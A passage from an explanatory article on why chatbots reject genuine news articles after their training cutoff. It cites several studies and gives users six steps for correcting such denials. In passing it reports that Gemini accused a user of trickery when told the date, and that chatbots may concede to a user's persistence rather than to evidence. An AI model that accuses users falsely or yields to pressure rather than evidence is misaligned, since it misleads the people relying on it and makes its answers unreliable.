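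Google's guides to Gemini 3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash offer prompts and search as remedies for outdated knowledge and report no training of this kind, though Google may have done some privately. The closest published experiments give little reason to expect an easy fix. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried training on shifted dates, which mostly failed. Sutradhar and Roger's extra training made a model more likely to accept unfamiliar names, but all of those names were fictional, so the result was a rise in missed fabrications.

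Newer training data is the surest way to correct a chatbot's denial of a particular event, as the removal of the line about Trump from Claude's prompt suggests. But the data starts going out of date as soon as the developer stops collecting it.

### When a chatbot rejects a real article

None of these studies followed users trying to correct a false denial. The evidence for most of the following steps comes from other settings.

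1. **Make it search.** If the answer has no links, turn web search on or ask for a search outright. This has the best support, though Gemini 3 shows that it can fail.
2. **Ask what the article reports.** "What does this mean for the tram?" is likely to get a more useful answer than "Is this fake?", judging by Zhang and Stadie's forecasting test. The models in that test accepted the fakes too, so this helps only if you already have good reason to trust the article.
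3. **Allow "can't tell".** If you do want a verdict, offer the model a third answer. Metales and colleagues tested this with invented people, and it removed the false denials of single reports for both models whose results they give.
4. **Give the date, the outlet and the model's cutoff.** Anthropic lists the cutoffs of its models on a help page. This costs nothing, but Karpathy gave Gemini the date and it accused him of trickery. Nobody in these studies measured whether naming the outlet rescues a genuine article.
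5. **Add a report from a separate newsroom.** Check that it isn't the same agency story under another headline. More reports made models more willing to accept a claim, whether or not it was true.
6. **Start a new chat.** The old denial stays in the context of the old one. This is plausible but untested. Asking again can change the verdict by itself, as it did with DeepSeek, so a "yes" on the second attempt is not confirmation.

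Arguing with the chatbot is probably the worst option. The results of Dutta and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that concedes may be responding to your persistence rather than your evidence. If the answer matters, opening the newspaper's own website or calling the election office is quicker.
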